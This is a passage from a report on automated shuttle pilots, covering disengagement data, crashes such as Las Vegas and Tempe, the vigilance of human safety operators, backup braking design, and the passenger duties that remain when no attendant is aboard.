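The Yellowstone shuttles ran for 1,084 of their 1,512 scheduled hours, missing more than a quarter of the planned service. In its summary of both pilots in *NPS Emerging Mobility* (2022), the National Park Service added software updates to the list of causes. Although both routes were only about a mile and a half long, the agency concluded that such shuttles were "not ready to provide useful public transportation service in complex environments".

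### How often, and at whose choice

If the shuttles ran their planned hours on full days, the Wright Brothers shuttle had a disengagement about every half hour, and each Olli shuttle at Yellowstone had one about every hour and a quarter. The two pilots defined disengagements differently, and the Wright Brothers total included stops that might not have counted at Yellowstone, so the difference does not show that the Olli was the better vehicle.

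The disengagements in the Wright Brothers data were 82 emergency stops, 410 gentler "soft stops" and the 128 detours. Either the attendant or the vehicle's computer could trigger a soft stop, but the records attribute all 410 to the attendants. Cregger and colleagues could not tell whether this was a reporting error. If the records are right, attendants chose to slow the shuttle in two-thirds of the disengagements, possibly before they needed to. The evaluators saw an attendant switch to manual mode in anticipation of trouble. They also noted that many attendants worked on the pilot, and some may have trusted the vehicle more than others.

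The route made an even larger difference. The two Yellowstone shuttles together averaged 42.5 disengagements a day on four full days near the end of the lodge service, compared with 6.8 on four full days near the end of the campground service. On the lodge route, the shuttles spent more time in the parking area, and most disengagements happened near the lodges. Four days per route is a small sample, and a system error had destroyed all the June records. Still, the rate for the same vehicles changed sixfold within two months, which is a strong reason not to apply one site's figure to another.

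A rate per mile would be easier to compare, but Yellowstone's mileage is uncertain. Robotics and Automation News (2021) gave Beep's totals as 4,000 trips and 2,100 miles. The official evaluation counted 2,544 trips on routes of about 1.5 miles, or nearly 4,000 miles if every trip was a full loop. The two counts probably use different definitions of a trip. The shuttles' position data were also poor, with 54 of the 478 disengagements recorded away from the route.

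At the Wright Brothers memorial, the shuttle ran in automated mode about 87 per cent of the time. Cregger and colleagues called this promising but thought the technology was probably still far from running without someone aboard. The remaining 13 per cent included driving round obstacles, which somebody would still have to do. The disengagement totals are less useful for judging a shuttle with no staff, because they combine disengagements that attendants made out of caution with those caused by system failures.

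### What Optimus Ride told Boston, and what it left out

Optimus Ride's quarterly reports give examples and general causes of takeovers, but not the number of takeovers. The company had driven more than 2,400 miles in automated mode by the end of September 2018, nearly half of them in Boston. By the end of December, its total for Massachusetts was over 3,700 miles. Without a count of takeovers, readers can't use these mileages to work out how often safety drivers stepped in.

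The later reports contain even less. From the last quarter of 2020 to the middle of 2021, Optimus Ride drove over 2,000 miles in Boston's Seaport district and the marine industrial park there. Optimus Ride (2021) had "no notable takeovers to report" for this period. Most of the driving was manual, because staff were collecting data and testing sensors in bad weather, and the streets were quiet during the pandemic. The company's report on the third quarter of 2021 also listed no notable takeovers and again gave manual data collection as a reason.

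A safety driver who is already driving cannot take over from the system, so these quarters are not evidence that the software had improved. The company did some automated testing in both periods but did not say how many miles the testing covered. It also did not define "notable", so routine takeovers may have gone unreported.

The reports also lack any breakdown by private site, understandably, since they were progress reports to a city about tests on its public roads. But the company carried most of its passengers elsewhere, and none of these reports gives the number of takeovers at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. Reporters who rode there described a few takeovers, but they took too few rides to estimate a takeover rate.

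In its reports for late 2018 and the third quarter of 2019, Optimus Ride said it had "no accidents, failures, or disruptions" to report. On the preview day at the Navy Yard, however, a shuttle under manual control had reversed into a private car. The company may have meant the statement to cover only its tests in Massachusetts, which would exclude the service that carried the most people.

### Collisions and injuries with an employee aboard

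Mcity (2020) reported no major incidents or injuries on its campus service between June 2018 and December 2019. It partly credited training, safety rules, and daily contact among the conductors, Mcity staff and Navya's support team. Three conductors worked the route in shifts of about four hours, because Mcity expected people who were only "mentally driving" to become tired or bored.

Mcity had expected its shuttles to cover only about 7,500 miles in a year. Even with no injuries over that distance, the true rate could be as high as one injury every 2,500 miles, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Neither the announcement nor the earlier case study gives the number of times conductors stepped in, although conductors had an online form for reporting errors and a button for marking interesting behaviour by other road users in the data. The shuttle's contribution to Mcity's result therefore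 can't be separated from the conductor's.

A Navya shuttle collided with a lorry in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying passengers. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), the lorry was reversing into an alley across the shuttle's path. The shuttle detected it at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and was programmed to stop three metres short of any obstacle. It had almost stopped when the attendant pressed an emergency button. He and the passengers then waved at the lorry driver, and he struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt.

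Vanian (2017), in *Self-Driving Bus Crashes on its First Day in Las Vegas*, quoted the city's first account, which was that the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do". The shuttle had stopped for an obstacle, as it was supposed to, but a human driver could also have sounded the horn or backed away. The attendant needed the handheld controller to do either, and he did not fetch it from the closed compartment at one end of the cabin where it was stored.

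Sounding the horn would have been the simplest response. The lorry driver had looked away to watch a pedestrian in the alley, and he told investigators he had assumed the shuttle would stop at a reasonable distance. If the attendant had been holding the controller, eleven seconds might have been enough to warn the driver. Reversing would have taken longer, because the emergency button had switched off the motor and the attendant would have had to check the road behind.

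The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the lorry driver reversed, expecting the shuttle to leave him enough room. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, it also found that the crash happened partly because the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. KNPR's *Feds* (2019) reported that he lacked quick access to the controller. Keolis, which operated the shuttle, had kept the controller where he could not reach it quickly. It later told attendants to take the controller out at the start of every trip and keep it available.

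Drivers also reversed into the Yellowstone shuttles twice, in June and August 2021. Eight passengers were aboard during the first collision, but no one reported an injury. The second damaged the shuttle so badly that it took no further part in the pilot. Investigations found neither the shuttle nor its attendant at fault, and concluded that the drivers either could not see the shuttle fully or had expected it to stop sooner. As in Las Vegas, the other driver had misjudged what the shuttle would do. A horn within the attendant's reach is a modest precaution against such collisions, and a shuttle with no staff would need some other way to sound it.

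In February 2020, a passenger in Columbus, Ohio, fell from a seat when an EasyMile shuttle stopped suddenly. As with the injury in Detroit, an attendant could hardly have reacted in time to prevent the stop. Checking seat belts before setting off would have protected the passenger better than watching the road.

In other cases, the employee was driving. An Olli shuttle crashed in Whitby, Ontario, in December 2021, reportedly under manual control. If so, the attendant was driving with no second employee to warn of a mistake. In June 2021, another Olli, which Beep operated in Dunedin, Florida, struck a pedestrian while its attendant was driving manually. After that crash, the Yellowstone shuttles received extra cameras to reduce their blind spots.

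These cases do not show that attendants drive worse than the automated system, because attendants often take over in the most awkward places and, in a pod, steer with a handheld controller. But a service cannot assume that every takeover makes the shuttle safer. The person who takes over needs a clear view, suitable controls and regular practice driving manually. Mcity required its conductors to practise manual driving on a closed track at least every three months.

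## How reliably can a person supervise a shuttle that drives itself?

A person supervising a self-driving shuttle may have nothing to do for several minutes and then only a second or two to act. Few people can stay ready for long, and it probably gets harder as the system improves and gives them less to do. A service can run for months before anyone notices that the supervisor's attention lapses, because a lapse does harm only if the system fails in the same few seconds.

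### Attention and fatigue

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for a rare event *vigilance*. Calvert, Parkin and colleagues at the University of the West of England reviewed the evidence on it before the Mi-Link minibus trial in Oxfordshire. Their review, *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (2019), reports that vigilance fell within the first 15 minutes, and sometimes within five, in tasks such as air traffic control, factory inspection and long-distance driving. The Navy Yard loop took eight minutes, so a safety driver there would have passed the 15-minute mark before finishing a second lap.

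In a 2008 review of behavioural and neural measurements, cited by Calvert and colleagues, Warm and colleagues concluded that people tire because watching takes so much mental effort, although boredom seems the more obvious cause. If they are right, shorter stints should help more than telling drivers to concentrate.

A driving simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues in 2013 came closer to the safety driver's job. In one version, simulated gusts kept pushing the car off course and the participants had to correct it. In the other, the car drove itself and they only watched. Within thirty minutes, those steering against the wind felt distressed and overloaded, while those watching lost interest in the task. Only the watchers became worse at braking or steering in an emergency.

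The participants' reports of fatigue may also have revealed the problem before their performance dropped, so regularly asking safety drivers how alert they feel could be useful. However, Calvert and colleagues note that a short simulator session leaves out much of what happens on a real road.

Mental activity alone may not keep a person ready to drive. *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation* (Martelaro, Fox and colleagues, 2022) cites a pilot study in which people reacted more slowly the longer they had been away from driving, whether or not their minds had been busy. A safety driver who chats to stay awake may therefore still be slow to brake.

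Ordinary driving is tiring too, so a fully alert bus driver is an unrealistic comparison. The West of England review describes a survey of 1,353 London bus drivers in which 21 per cent said they had to fight sleepiness at least two or three times a week. Seventeen per cent had fallen asleep at the wheel in the previous year.

### Trust that grows with every quiet lap

Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its performance justifies. It is hard to recognise from inside the vehicle, because a long run of good laps is also a sound reason to trust the system more.

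The Mi-Link interviews show this trust growing among professional drivers. Flower and colleagues interviewed the same six safety operators near the end of the five-week business park service and again about four weeks into the longer service to the railway station. At first several were frightened, and they took control "for every small reason". By the second round they let the bus drive almost the whole route when it was empty or traffic was light. One said that when the bus mounted the kerb at a roundabout, he did not take over immediately because it "usually corrects itself".

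The bus had improved between the interviews, so some of this extra trust was justified. But the researchers warn that a driver who trusts the system too little during training may trust it too much later. An assessment at the end of training would miss this change.

Taking over too readily can also injure someone. At the Tokyo Games, a shuttle stopped, but its operator overrode the system, wrongly assuming that a blind Paralympian could see the shuttle and would not cross. The shuttle hit the athlete. Martelaro and colleagues attribute the collision to a failure of the human and the automation to work together, not to the operator alone. The operator needed to know why the shuttle had stopped before deciding that it could go.

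### Driving skill

The best evidence that people lose skills when automation does the work comes from aviation. Martelaro and colleagues cite research in which pilots' manual flying skills declined as they used automation more. In another study, pilots struggled with the mental tasks of flying when the automation degraded, often because their minds had wandered.

These findings probably apply to shuttles, though the jobs differ. Aircraft pilots often have minutes to sort out a problem, while a driver has seconds. A shuttle attendant may also have to steer with a joystick, and few people have the years of practice with one that they have with a steering wheel.

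Brookhuis and de Waard tested 25 professional bus drivers in a simulator and concluded in 2006 that an ordinary licence should not qualify anyone for a partly automated vehicle without thorough preparation. This supports training before the job starts, but does not show how quickly a bus driver's skill fades after months of supervising.

The Mi-Link drivers were well placed to keep their driving skills because they usually spent two days a week on the automated bus and the rest of their working week driving ordinary buses. A full-time shuttle attendant gets far less driving practice unless the employer schedules it, and the need for scheduled practice grows as the shuttle improves.

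### What the Mi-Link drivers reported

First Bus advertised the Mi-Link job on a noticeboard at a depot west of London, then screened applicants by driving experience, collisions in the past five years, public complaints and attitude towards the trial. The drivers had already passed the company's normal selection for bus work. Flower and colleagues concluded that psychological tests were unnecessary for this group, but might be needed for recruits without that background or for a job with long periods of uninterrupted automated driving.

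A working day ran from 7 a.m. to 6.30 p.m., with two half-hour breaks. At first, the pairs planned to swap seats every two hours. They found the work intense and cut the stints to one hour, but went back to two within four days. Most said they could manage longer, since they were used to driving ordinary buses for four hours at a time.

All six said the work was not boring, and none reported trouble concentrating. They finished the day less tired than after a normal bus shift. Some of the reasons they gave had little to do with automation, such as handling no cash, carrying fewer passengers and driving at no more than 20 mph on the business park.

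The drivers were rarely passive for long, which may explain why their answers seem to contradict the laboratory research. Three of them said they took control two to four times on each 12-minute circuit. They also had to press icons at crossings and could rest for a few minutes between runs. Flower and colleagues suggest that the system's limitations may have helped the drivers do better than they would have with a perfect vehicle. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about how well people would supervise a shuttle that needed intervention only once a week.

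Both services ran without a safety incident or near miss over a combined 12 weeks. That does not show how attentive the drivers were, and those who enjoyed the work and wanted to continue may have been less willing to admit lapses.

One driver said he learned from watching his colleague and the bus while he was not driving. Flower et al. think a colleague's presence may have helped prevent inattention, but they could not separate its effect from that of the frequent takeovers.

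### The crash in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo with one operator behind the wheel, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

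The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, so it relied on the operator to respond. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

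The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Tempe police calculated that she had spent almost a third of the last 22 minutes looking down.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against *automation complacency*, the inattention that comes from relying on a system.

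Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two to one. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the company had previously encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its safety rules. An operator working alone had no colleague to notice the phone. An Uber spokesman said after the crash that the second person had been there for data work, not safety. The NTSB found that removing the second operator took away a safeguard and gave the remaining one more to do, though it accepted that a new tablet display had made monitoring simpler.

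Uber had other ways to check on its operators. It banned mobile devices while driving, kept a camera facing the operator, and had a policy of reviewing footage at random. But the NTSB found that the company rarely used these methods, and IEEE Spectrum reported that Uber could not give investigators any records of phone checks.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a company-wide safety management system. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, that recommendation was closed in April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving unit.

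In a critique on the website Visual Expert, a consultant objected that the probable cause "points the finger" at the operator. The objection is partly fair, since the company gave one person a job that people are known to do badly and then rarely checked on her. But she chose to stream a show, which is different from the gradual loss of attention that laboratory studies measure. The crash is therefore stronger evidence about how employers supervise operators than about the limits of a person who is trying to watch the road.

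### Which lessons apply at 15 mph

The lesson about inattention applies almost unchanged to a slow shuttle. The distance it needs to stop is

*d = vt + v²/(2a)*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the time the driver takes to react, and *a* the rate of braking. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and moderate braking of 3 m/s², a shuttle at 15 mph (6.7 m/s) travels about 10 m before the brakes act and 7.5 m while they slow it, for a total of about 17.5 m. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the top speed of the Navy Yard vehicles, the total is 37.6 m.

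The Tempe operator looked down for about five seconds. In that time a shuttle at 15 mph covers 33.5 m, almost twice its stopping distance. A pedestrian could step out and be hit before the safety driver looked up, unless the system braked by itself.

Injuries are likely to be less severe at shuttle speeds. At 15 mph, a vehicle has about 15 per cent of the kinetic energy it would have at 39 mph, the impact speed in Tempe. Many shuttles also brake too readily, whereas Uber's car held back from braking, so a distracted employee on such a shuttle is less likely to be a pedestrian's only protection. But this depends on how the company has set up the braking, and one that makes its shuttle less sensitive to false alarms may come to rely more on its staff.

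Braking harder, at 5 m/s² instead of 3, would shorten the stop by 3 m from 15 mph and by 8.3 m from 25 mph. From 15 mph, a driver who reacted half a second sooner would shorten it by slightly more than 3 m, without any risk to the passengers.

Harder braking is a particular problem for standing passengers. To stay upright without holding on, they would have to lean back about 17 degrees when the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s² and 27 degrees at 5 m/s². A passenger who does not expect the stop has no time to lean, so their upper body keeps moving forward while the floor slows their feet. In the first half second, a loose bag on a smooth floor would slide nearly 40 cm at 3 m/s² and more than 60 cm at 5 m/s².

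The injury in Detroit and the fall in Columbus showed that neither a handhold nor a seat is enough by itself. When all passengers are seated and belted, a shuttle can brake harder for a pedestrian with less risk of injuring them. The Navy Yard's converted cars had this advantage over a pod with standing passengers because they carried only seated passengers.

Sudden braking can also surprise the driver behind. One Mi-Link operator complained that drivers followed too closely because they did not realise the bus drove itself and might stop unexpectedly. He wanted a sign on the back telling them to keep their distance, although the bus already had "Autonomous Vehicle" there in large letters.

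### Are two people safer than one?

Calvert and colleagues describe guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium that recommends two people aboard for initial trials, with a clear and immediate way to communicate. The person watching the software on a laptop can sometimes see trouble before it is visible through the windscreen. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found job descriptions in which the two crew members alternated between driving and watching the software, which gives each a rest from the road.

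Suppose the software operator sees a warning on the laptop and needs one second to tell the driver what is wrong, and the driver then takes the usual 1.5 seconds to react. At 15 mph, the shuttle needs about 24 m to stop, instead of 17.5 m if the driver notices the problem directly. The laptop's warning therefore saves time only if it appears more than a second before the driver would have noticed the problem.

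If the shuttle has lost its position or is planning a path over the kerb, the software operator may be able to warn the driver many seconds before the driver would notice the problem. If a child runs out from behind a parked lorry, the driver will probably be braking before the operator has finished giving a warning.

In Tempe, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. If a second operator had noticed her on a display immediately, they might have warned the driver in time. But a second operator might equally have been labelling data, or have assumed that the driver had seen her.

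Two people may also miss the same thing. Suppose, for illustration, that each overlooks one hazard in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would overlook the same hazard only one time in a hundred. But if the second person were 50 per cent likely to overlook any hazard the first had overlooked, both would miss one in twenty. A crew on a familiar loop could miss the same hazard for many reasons. Both may be looking into the same low sun or turning towards the same passenger, and both may trust the system because they have watched it handle the last hundred laps. Each may also relax because the other seems to be paying attention.

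Talking with a colleague may keep a tired driver awake, and a colleague who handles the passengers' questions removes one distraction. But the two can also distract each other, especially late in a quiet shift. A company can reduce this risk by limiting conversation to the driving task while the shuttle is moving, although it then loses some of the benefit of having a second person on board.

Some of what the second person does can be done without a second person on board. A replacement driver waiting at a stop can give the driver a break, and a camera can detect when the driver looks down at a phone. But neither can read out the shuttle's planned path, and a camera deters phone use only if someone acts on what it records.

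Neither the Mi-Link interviews nor the Tempe investigation compared lone drivers with pairs under controlled conditions. Flower and colleagues had no separate group of lone drivers, and the NTSB based its view of the second operator on a single crash. A fair test would put lone drivers and pairs on the same closed route for full shifts, introduce the same faults without warning, and measure how soon each crew acted. It should also include lone drivers with an attention monitor. Uber added the monitor and the second operator together after Tempe, so its experience cannot show how much each contributed.

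## Which duties must move elsewhere when nobody is on board?

A lone attendant prevents crashes, reports faults and looks after passengers. When a company takes that person off the shuttle, each duty has to pass to the vehicle, remote staff, on-site workers or the passengers.

Staff on the shuttles in Brooklyn, Detroit and the national parks performed most of the driving duties in the table below. Most of the passenger duties come from *Automated Passenger Services* by Knightley and Avis (2024), a study by the research company TRL for the UK Department for Transport.

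| Duty | Possible replacement | What is still difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road and brake or steer at once | Vehicle function | Nobody aboard notices what the sensors miss |
| Suspend service in bad weather | Vehicle function, remote staff | The system has to recognise that its own view is poor |
| Decide when to restart after a stop | Vehicle function, remote staff | A camera may not show someone close to the wheels |
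| Get past a parked car or fallen branch | Vehicle function, remote staff, or site staff who clear the road | Passengers may wait a long time |
| Warn another driver with the horn | Vehicle function, remote staff | The system has to recognise that the driver has not seen the shuttle |
| Move a broken-down shuttle | Site staff | Someone has to get there |
| Record faults and what led to them | Vehicle function, remote staff | A log may not show that a stop frightened the passengers |
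| Lower a wheelchair ramp | Vehicle function | Ramps break, and a wheelie bin can block one |
| Help a passenger into a seat and stow crutches | Site staff at stops; nothing yet on the vehicle | Most stops have no staff |
| Secure a wheelchair | Site staff; a vehicle function in early development | The passenger needs to know that the chair is secure |
| Check that passengers are belted or steady | Vehicle function for belts; nothing reliable yet for people standing | People's balance varies widely |
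| Prevent overcrowding | Vehicle function: an announcement and a refusal to move | Passengers can ignore the announcement |
| Notice illness and give first aid | Remote staff and other passengers; nothing yet for first aid to someone riding alone | Some emergencies have few visible signs |
| Deter harassment | Cameras, remote staff, patrols by site staff | Nobody may be near enough to step in |
| Lead an evacuation | Announcements, remote staff, passengers | Some passengers cannot get out unaided |
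| Meet an ambulance or fire crew | Remote staff, site staff | The crew has to know how to make the vehicle safe |

### A brake fault with nobody aboard

If the computer that controls a shuttle's main brakes fails while four passengers are riding round the Navy Yard at 15 mph, a safety driver in a converted car could press the pedal, which works the brakes hydraulically, without the computer. With no staff aboard, the vehicle has to handle the next few seconds by itself.

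The system must first detect the fault. A second computer can check for a signal from the brake computer many times a second and treat a missing signal as a failure. The system can also compare the braking it requested with how much the shuttle slowed. The shuttle travels 3.4 m during every half second of delay. Faults are harder to detect when the data still look normal. For example, a sensor behind a film of mud may keep reporting an empty road.

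The system then has to choose a response, such as continuing slowly to the next stop, pulling over, or braking at once in the lane, depending on what still works and where the shuttle is. A safety driver can look around and decide, but without one the vehicle has only its programmed rules, and the designers may not have anticipated that combination of fault and place.

Designers need to know how close to a pedestrian crossing a vehicle can be, at a given speed, before it can no longer stop in time and can only reduce the harm. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out this calculation. If the shuttle takes half a second to react and its backup brakes slow it at 3 m/s², that point is about 11 m before the crossing. With half that braking, it is about 18 m before. The distance also depends on the load and the road surface, so a full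 shuttle on a wet road needs a larger margin.

The emergency stop can fail too. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) includes a case in which a driverless road vehicle fails to carry out a "safe halt" and hits an occupied car stopped on the hard shoulder. The same analysis notes that a driver can stop the vehicle with a pneumatic foot brake, which is not possible when the driver's seat is empty.

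If the brakes work, the shuttle should reach a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that the safety standard ISO 21448 does not specify who or what brings a vehicle to that state. With no staff on board, only the vehicle or a remote worker can do it, and the remote worker cannot help if the fault has also cut the radio link.

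Once the shuttle has stopped, it needs hazard lights, a parking brake that holds without power, and a rule for when to lock the doors. Locked doors keep passengers out of traffic but could trap them in a fire.

The vehicle also has to handle people touching the controls. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how vehicles leave a minimal risk condition, gives high priority to preventing accidental contact from ending automated driving. Optimus Ride would have had to change this in its cars before removing its staff, because a passenger who knocked the steering wheel could have switched the car to manual control with nobody driving.

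Whether a stopped shuttle can restart depends on why it stopped. If steam from a manhole interfered with its sensors, it can continue once the view is clear and traffic allows, but if its brakes failed, it should wait for a technician or, at most, move slowly to a safer spot. In Detroit, attendants made these decisions. Without them, either the system has to identify the cause reliably or a remote worker has to identify it from the data and cameras.

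### Backup brakes, steering, power and computers

*Redundancy* means having a second way to do something if the first fails. For brakes, this could be a second hydraulic circuit or an electric brake strong enough to stop the shuttle by itself. Designers can also make brakes that engage when the power fails. Lorries have long used a similar design, in which air pressure holds the parking brakes off and a loss of pressure applies them.

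Steering needs a backup mainly on bends. On a straight road, a shuttle braking from 15 mph at 3 m/s² stops within 7.5 m and has little time to drift. But if its wheels straightened while it braked on a bend with a 20 m radius, it would stop about 1.4 m outside its intended path, which may be enough to mount the pavement. A second steering motor would let it follow the bend as it stopped.

One blown fuse can disable two brake controllers that share a power supply, so each needs its own. The backup computer should also differ from the main one, because two computers running the same software on the same sensor data will overlook the same pedestrian. The backup can be much simpler, since it only has to stop the vehicle safely, not complete the route.

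A backup can also fail unnoticed, because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. Suppose the main brake and the backup each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently of each other. If staff test the backup every ten hours, it will already be broken about one in every 2,000 times the main brake fails. If they test it every 2,500 hours, that rises to about one in nine. A safety driver who uses the pedal every day would probably notice a weak brake much sooner. Without a safety driver, the vehicle or the site staff have to test the backup regularly.

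### When stopping is dangerous

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* uses definitions by Stolte and colleagues, in which a fail-safe system stops doing its job after a fault but maintains a safe state. A minimal risk condition can fall short of this because it may carry more risk than people have agreed to accept. For example, a shuttle with excellent emergency brakes will stop reliably, but it will sometimes stop in an unsafe place.

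A shuttle stopped on a pedestrian crossing makes people walk round it, perhaps into a lane where drivers cannot see them, and may block the dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs. If it stops on a railway crossing, passengers may have to get out quickly. To avoid stopping there after a fault, the shuttle needs enough working steering, power and computing to keep driving for several more seconds.

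An airport apron has few ordinary cars, but aircraft need much of the space. A shuttle that stops on a taxi route can hold up a plane, and one that stops behind a plane may be exposed to its engine blast. Passengers who open the doors and walk away could be in more danger than those who stay inside. An attendant can keep them aboard and drive the shuttle clear with a handheld controller. Without an attendant, the shuttle must be programmed to avoid certain parts of the apron, and the airport needs someone who can reach the shuttle quickly.

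A shuttle that stops in front of an ambulance may endanger a patient elsewhere. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) analyses publicly documented incidents in which automated vehicles stopped or misread people. Some obstructed traffic or interfered with emergency responses, and others created access problems for passengers and pedestrians. These incidents show what kinds of problem occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because journalists and city officials are more likely to record a blocked ambulance than an uneventful stop.

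A reasonable stopping place can become worse as traffic changes. *Automated vehicles* recommends leaving such a place as soon as possible, although on a hard shoulder a remote worker has time to decide what to do. On a private site, the owner can mark safe places to stop and keep them clear.

### What EasyMile announced in 2019

In June 2019, two months before the Navy Yard service opened, EasyMile announced a version of its EZ10 pod that it called ready to run without an attendant. Intelligent Transport's *First shuttle without on-board attendant ready for operation* (2019) attributed this to a "brand new safety architecture". The shuttle carried up to 15 people and was meant for low-density areas and large private sites such as factories and airports.

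EasyMile disclosed some of its changes, including redesigned sensors, a built-in automated ramp and anchor points for wheelchairs. One of its services had run for eight months without an attendant. A supervisor in a remote control centre watched live data from the shuttle and made sure that someone could communicate with the passengers.

In its announcement, EasyMile gave no details of the shuttle's safety architecture, such as whether it had backup brakes, steering, power or computers, or how it would respond if one of them failed. The company also did not name the site or give the mileage or number of stops for the eight-month service. Its chief executive, Gilbert Gagnaire, said the technology had reached the necessary "maturity and reliability level", but added that shuttles without attendants mostly ran in controlled environments.

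The company also reported 600,000 km of driving at more than 230 sites, an average of about 2,600 km per site. By its account, most driverless services at the time still had one or two attendants aboard, so the total is weak evidence of how the shuttle behaved without them. The eight months are better evidence, but without the mileage or the number of faults, readers cannot tell how severely that period tested the design.

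The anchor points give a wheelchair user somewhere to attach the chair, but EasyMile did not explain who would fasten it.

### What drivers do for passengers

Knightley and Avis looked only at duties of this kind, not driving. They drew on published research, two roundtables and ten interviews to list 66 things that drivers of buses, coaches and private hire cars do for passengers. They rated 24 as fairly easy to replace without anyone aboard ("green"), 21 as possible but with problems ("yellow"), 15 as difficult ("orange") and six as impossible at present ("red"). They acknowledge that other analysts might rate the duties differently. The ratings cover only technical feasibility, not cost or whether passengers would accept the replacement.

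Closely related boarding duties can have different ratings. Lowering a ramp is rated green because some vehicles already do it automatically, although a government official warned the researchers that such ramps are prone to failure. Recognising that someone needs help getting in is also green, since the passenger could enter this in an app. Giving that help, by steadying someone into a seat and stowing their crutches, is red. A passenger could therefore report needing help and find nobody on board to provide it. The app would also exclude some of the people it is meant for, because disabled people are less likely to own smartphones.

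When no staff are on board, wheelchairs must be secured some other way, because a loose chair could injure its user and other passengers. The researchers considered a docking station with an automatic seat belt the most promising design, but it was still in early development. The passenger also needs confirmation, which they can see, hear or feel, that the chair is secure.

Making sure that everyone is steady before the vehicle moves is red, even though cameras with image-recognition software might do part of the job. Software would struggle to set one threshold for people who walk and stand differently, and another passenger could block the camera. Knightley and Avis note that trains leave without this check. A small shuttle can avoid much of the problem by carrying only seated passengers and not moving until sensors show that they have fastened their belts. But a passenger could then delay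 everyone by leaving a belt undone, and someone would have to persuade them to fasten it.

Illness is harder to handle because, although a seizure is visible, a stroke may look like sleep. The study rates both noticing and dealing with a medical emergency as orange. If software misses an emergency, a passenger could die, and if it raises false alarms, ambulances would be sent for nothing. Another passenger may help, but someone riding late may be alone. Where the shuttle should go is also unclear. On a short private loop, continuing to the gate to meet an ambulance may be better than stopping, and a remote worker would have to decide that quickly.

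Deterring harassment is rated only yellow. The suggested replacements include visible cameras, announcements and life-size pictures of attendants. Knightley and Avis warn that passengers may stop taking these seriously if nothing happens to people who misbehave. Yellow seems generous, because cameras cannot separate two passengers, though they may help the police afterwards. One transport operator pointed to London's Docklands Light Railway, whose driverless trains have patrolling staff.

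The study rates evacuation orange. A recording can direct passengers to the door on the left, but it cannot detect a fire on that side or help a wheelchair user out. Noticing the fire is a separate duty, which the study rates red, along with noticing a fight, a lost child or a passenger about to be sick. Some of the 66 duties are legal requirements for which the researchers found no clear solution.

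### London in 2026 and Boston in 2019

Two years after the TRL study, London politicians found many of the same gaps in plans for driverless taxis. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) reported in its foreword that the vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible, and that operators proposed to run them with no driver on board to help older or disabled people. The committee had heard no convincing proposals to protect passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion. It also heard of "disjointed interactions" with emergency services.

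The committee wants Transport for London, the city's transport authority, to require clear plans on all of these points before it consents to a service. The committee also called for better liaison between operators, the police and emergency services (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*).

These taxi findings do not all apply equally well to shuttles on private sites. Harassment by another passenger is more likely in a shuttle, where strangers share a small cabin, than in a taxi, where passengers often travel alone or with companions. A private site can have someone stationed nearby to help, but ambulance crews may know its roads less well than public streets.

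techUK, a trade association for technology companies, disputed some of the committee's findings. It argued that the committee had underestimated how proven the technology was and had given too little weight to existing safeguards and likely benefits. On accessibility, it agreed that companies should design the services together with disabled people.

Seven years earlier, in September 2019, Optimus Ride held a workshop in Greater Boston with the state's transportation department and the city's Office of New Urban Mechanics. The Navy Yard service had opened a month before. Local and state police and ambulance staff discussed emergency protocols for a fully driverless vehicle, learned about levels of automation and sensors, and toured the company's garage. They also gave its engineers and operations staff feedback on a First Responder Plan, which the city and state were to publish in early 2020.

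The company's account gives the topic of the discussion but none of the answers, and it does not mention firefighters. A paramedic who reaches a stopped shuttle needs to know that it will not drive away, how to open the doors from outside and whom to call. A fire crew also needs to know where the battery is and how to disconnect it. If there is no safety driver aboard to ask, responders need training beforehand, clear labels on the vehicle or a remote worker who answers immediately.

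While its shuttles were carrying passengers in Brooklyn, Optimus Ride was testing early designs for how passengers would interact with a vehicle that had nobody at the wheel. So it was still working out how to replace what its staff did for passengers.

### Should someone stay aboard anyway?

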